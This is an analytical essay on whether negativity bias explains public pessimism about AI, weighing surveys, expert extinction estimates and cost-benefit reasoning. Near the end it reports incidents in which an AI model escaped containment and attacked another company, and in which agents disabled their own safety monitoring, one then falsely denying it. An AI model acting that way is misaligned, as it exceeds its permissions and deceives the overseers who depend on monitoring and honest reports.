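None of these analyses covers September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg, in *Fortune*'s *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), compares it with earlier warnings. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

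If negativity bias is a fixed part of human nature, it was as strong in February as in September. It may help explain why people read all three warnings, but it doesn't explain why one had a hundred times as many readers as another.

Lichtenberg gives several explanations. By September most Americans opposed new data centres, so Coxon had an audience that was already angry with the industry. Other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The last explanation is an availability cascade, a term the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use for a claim seeming more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as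 a false one.

A cascade would fit Diamandis's view that attention to danger feeds on itself. But Hubinger's reply was new information from someone in a position to know, and readers who took the warning more seriously because of it were responding to evidence. Coxon's wording may also have helped, since a warning that everyone might die is much stronger than Leike's complaint that safety came second to "shiny products". With only a few resignations to compare, and no random assignment, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

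### What readers come to believe

X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several, so a hundred million views does not mean a hundred million people were persuaded.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested beliefs directly in three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

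The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So alarming headlines can change what people believe about AI, as Diamandis supposes. The change was small, though, and the increase on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Even after reading these headlines, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for years, which could have a larger effect or could leave people numb.

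Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI policy, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting engagement. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they are about extinction, though extinction is the more frightening subject.

Click data can't show whether negativity bias or the amygdala explains pessimism about AI. Upworthy's archive has totals for each headline but no data on individual readers, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how anyone felt. A person might click on a warning about AI out of fear, out of curiosity, or to argue with it in the comments. Clicks also leave out people who read a headline and scroll on, about 99 in 100 at Upworthy. Yet some volunteers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments changed their minds after seeing only headlines and opening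 lines.

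## Whether explaining the fear answers the warnings about AI

Even if negativity bias causes most pessimism about AI, the things people worry about could still happen. Diamandis's explanation counts against the warnings only if worried people have little other basis for their views. Surveys give some idea of what other reasons they have.

### What Americans worry about

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has tracked American feelings about AI since 2021. In June 2026, 52 percent of adults felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 9 percent felt the reverse, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Seventy-one percent expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

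Diamandis's claim fits the public's pessimism about AI, but it explains the timing less well. The yearly results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) show concern rising from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52 percent in August 2023, and hardly changing since. Negativity bias may have amplified people's reaction to ChatGPT and the coverage of it, but it can't have produced the jump alone, because people's brains didn't change in those eight months.

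An earlier Pew survey fits his account better. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 percent of adults expected AI to be bad for society and 16 percent expected it to be good. For their own lives, 31 percent expected it to be bad and 23 percent expected it to be good. People know their own lives first-hand and learn about society largely from the news, so gloomy news could make them more pessimistic about society than about themselves. Optimism bias could also produce this difference.

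In Pew Research Center's September 2025 report, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57 percent of respondents rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked why, 27 percent of that group mainly said that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 percent cited false information, 17 percent the difficulty of controlling AI, and 11 percent crime and other malicious uses. An instinct for detecting predators seems unlikely to explain a worry about slowly losing critical thinking. People can invent reasons for a feeling they already have, so these answers don't rule out a bias, but they are specific enough to check.

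### What AI researchers expect

If ignorance and alarming news cause pessimism about AI, people who work on AI should be more optimistic, and in most respects they are. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences, all surveyed in 2024.

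| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The top three rows support Diamandis's claim. But the experts also had more to gain, and 76 percent of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. The row on truck drivers is harder for him to explain, because the public was more hopeful than the experts, and a general bias towards bad news should have made it less hopeful. Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

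O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3 percent named an existential risk as the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. Just 9 percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a separate survey.

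A danger can be real without being anyone's chief worry, and many AI researchers give extinction a real chance. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers, in several wordings, how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or something about as bad. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025. The median answer was 5 percent for most wordings and 10 percent for one. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

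About 68 percent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Nearly half of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. In his favor, Diamandis can cite the survey's finding that 55 percent of researchers thought people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

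Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the survey. He objected that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5 percent among researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines. Worried volunteers are therefore unlikely to have skewed the result, although researchers who have barely thought about the question are mostly guessing.

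The answers also vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates from the same data that the middle 90 percent of answers to the general version of the question ran from 0 to 70 percent. Many of these researchers are therefore far from the right figure, whatever it is. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts but 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the caution that no scientific method exists for finding such odds.

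Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. Language models have no amygdala, but they are trained on a great deal of human writing, including published surveys of experts, so Kauk doesn't treat their agreement as independent evidence.

Newer surveys suggest that worry has remained common among experts, though they measure different things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of turning catastrophic within five years. Their threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction and included losses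 of more than $100 billion, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A single bad hurricane can cost that much.

The people who know AI best are more hopeful than the public about its ordinary effects, as Diamandis would expect, but a large minority of them consider disaster a serious possibility. He would need another explanation for that view, because few of them rely on the news to learn about AI.

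### A different explanation from Diamandis

In *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem*, his newsletter of 23 August, Diamandis (2026) writes that people distrust the technology industry "because of what they observe happening", not out of ignorance. He says they hear the heads of AI labs warn that half of entry-level knowledge workers will lose their jobs. They also see models escape containment, companies that nobody outside can inspect, and billionaires becoming trillionaires while the minimum wage barely moves. "The labs created the fear," he writes. He blames the media only in the last item on his list, which is about the harm that data centres do to their neighbours.

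This is close to the opposite of the argument in *Abundance*. People who fear for their jobs because AI developers say those jobs will disappear are responding to warnings from people in a good position to know. The two explanations can both be partly true, since a bias could make people overreact to real warnings, but they call for different remedies. In August, Diamandis wanted the industry to produce visible results in health, housing, education and the cost of living, but by 30 November he was writing about the amygdala again.

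He also wrote in August that the backlash is economic and that "nobody cares about alignment". Three weeks later, after the warnings from Anthropic staff, a poll found that most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Many of them may care more about wages, but he was clearly wrong that nobody cares about alignment.

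### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but the idea was correct, and chemists accepted it because it fitted their experiments. Similarly, a worker might first have become afraid of AI because of a lurid headline and still be right to expect a layoff.

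Diamandis could fairly reply that the origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. Someone who reads the time from a station clock and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday should no longer trust the reading, although it might be correct. A person whose whole case against AI is a feeling of dread after an evening of bad news is in much the same position. If the news would have frightened them whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear is not evidence either way.

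Discounting one's own dread of AI doesn't show that AI is safe either, and the other evidence still has to be considered. Someone who asked AI researchers would find a median risk estimate of 5 percent and a great deal of disagreement.

The reply is also weaker against people who give reasons. Evan Hubinger's temperament could have influenced his estimate, but rebutting his statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving alignment would require producing a plan, not showing that he is nervous.

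### What a false alarm costs

According to error management theory, when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, a good detector will be biased towards the less harmful one. In Diamandis's story of the rustle, running from the wind wastes a little energy, while ignoring a tiger is usually fatal.

Suppose a precaution involves a loss of C and prevents a loss of L, and the danger is real with probability p. The precaution prevents a loss of p × L on average, so it is worth taking whenever p × L is greater than C, or equivalently whenever p is greater than C/L. If running is a loss of 1 and meeting the tiger is a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 percent. At Diamandis's rate of one tiger in a hundred rustles, running every time breaks even, because a hundred sprints add up to a loss of 100 and prevent a loss of 100. Most people would consider being eaten far worse than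 a hundred sprints. If it is as bad as 1,000 sprints, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and running every time is clearly worthwhile even though 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

This argument justifies running from the rustle, but not believing that a tiger is probably there. Someone who draws that conclusion from a rustle will be wrong 99 times in 100, and Diamandis is right about that. By the same reasoning, a person could think AI doom quite unlikely and still want strong precautions against it. Calling their fear exaggerated would not answer their case, which depends on the size of the loss.

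Diamandis gave the strongest reply to this in *The Real Fear Isn't AI* (June 2026). He argues that precautions against AI do more harm than a sprint does, because "every year we delay, people die from conditions AI could have helped detect." The world will be short of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries, and AI already helps to read retinal scans and flag cancers. Some 273 million children and young people are out of school, and many will never have a human tutor. He also gives the example of a mother in Lagos whose child has an undiagnosed heart defect and who can't wait through another decade of hearings.

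He is raising C in the formula. If the precaution costs 20 instead of 1, and the loss is still 100, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. The researchers' median of 5 percent would justify the cheap precaution but not the expensive one. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles, to 2 percent in the cheap case and 40 percent in the expensive one.

None of these numbers was measured, and people who fear extinction would object to the 100. If the loss includes everyone alive and every generation after them, L could be thousands of times larger than the harm from a delay, and the threshold would be tiny even with a large C. Diamandis could answer that a large enough L would justify almost any precaution against almost any risk.

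The size of C also depends on the precaution. Diamandis compares life with AI to life without it, but few of the people he is answering want hospitals to switch off the software that reads retinal scans. His own proposals of 30 November would pace the most advanced models and leave existing tools alone. A precaution like that might delay some cures, and it is fair to count the harm from that delay, but the harm would be much smaller than that of having no AI at all.

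### Biases that hide danger

Diamandis considers mainly the biases that make people too afraid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2025 book on AI doom, argued in a 2008 essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, that biases can also make people not afraid enough. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example. This makes them overrate dangers that the news covers heavily, as Diamandis says, but it also makes them underrate dangers that have never happened, such as human extinction. Yudkowsky gives the example of flood insurance, which many people decline even when the government subsidises it heavily. They seem to judge by the floods they remember, so a run of small floods leaves them unprepared for a large one.

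He adds that people respond weakly to scale. In one study, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If concern for people works the same way, we would greatly underestimate how much worse a disaster that killed everyone would be than one that killed a million.

Yudkowsky's essay also describes a bias that could exaggerate fears about AI. In the conjunction fallacy, people rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one, although every added detail makes it less likely. A step-by-step account of an AI takeover may therefore sound more probable than it should. His evidence comes from floods, birds and laboratory questions, not from opinions about AI. It shows that biases can make people overestimate or underestimate a risk, but not which effect is stronger.

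A reader who replied to Diamandis's June newsletter defended him with the same idea. The reader wrote that people fear "the death with a face and shrug at the death with a number", so a vivid AI catastrophe gets more attention than a child who dies undiagnosed. That may well be true, but it conflicts with the 2012 version of the argument, in which the dangers that kept the brain on permanent alert were merely probable.

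Yudkowsky ends by advising that anyone who thinks an opponent has made a psychological error should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong, because the psychology hardly matters if the facts are right. This advice applies to Yudkowsky as much as to Diamandis.

### Norbert Wiener's warnings

One way to challenge the warnings' factual claims is to look at how earlier warnings turned out. Diamandis says the warnings of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, "haven't come true yet".

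Diamandis is right about one of the warnings. In 1950 Wiener predicted that automation would cause unemployment far worse than the Depression of the 1930s, and it did not. He made a different kind of claim in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He argued that machines could outdo their designers in some respects and act too fast for people to step in. Anyone who used such a machine would need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He warned that a machine playing a war game by the wrong rules might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend.

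He did not say when the danger would arrive. He warned about machines that pursue goals on their own and act faster than people can supervise them. For most of the next six decades, few machines did so outside narrow tasks, so those years without disaster are weak evidence about what happens once such machines are common.

Incidents involving AI systems are now common enough for a first test of the warnings. In his August newsletter, Diamandis describes an OpenAI model that "hacked its way out", attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hacked its way back in. On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless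 over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The October cases closely match Wiener's 1960 warning. Someone gave the agents an ordinary task, and they pursued it in a way that nobody at OpenAI wanted. People found out while they could still intervene, and neither case came near a catastrophe. Diamandis can fairly say that the disaster Wiener feared hasn't happened, but the agents did go wrong in the way Wiener described.

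### Motives on both sides

Some of the argument about AI fear is about who gains from it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the rewards for predicting doom. A company can use fear to win regulations that burden its competitors. It can also impress investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world seems valuable. Individuals get attention and praise, which leads them to make stronger warnings, and they then feel bound to stay consistent with those warnings. This explanation fits a founder raising money better than it fits Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic, although Coxon did get attention.

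Optimists can profit from their message too. Diamandis co-founded BOLD Capital Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in new technology, so he does better if the public welcomes it. In his June newsletter on what would be lost by going without AI, he urges investors to back companies that tackle big problems. The newsletter ends with a job advertisement for Abundance360, his community for entrepreneurs and executives.

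Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he says he usually argues about what a policy would do. Diamandis's claims should likewise be judged apart from his motives. His figure for missing health workers comes from the World Health Organization, and his investments don't affect its accuracy.
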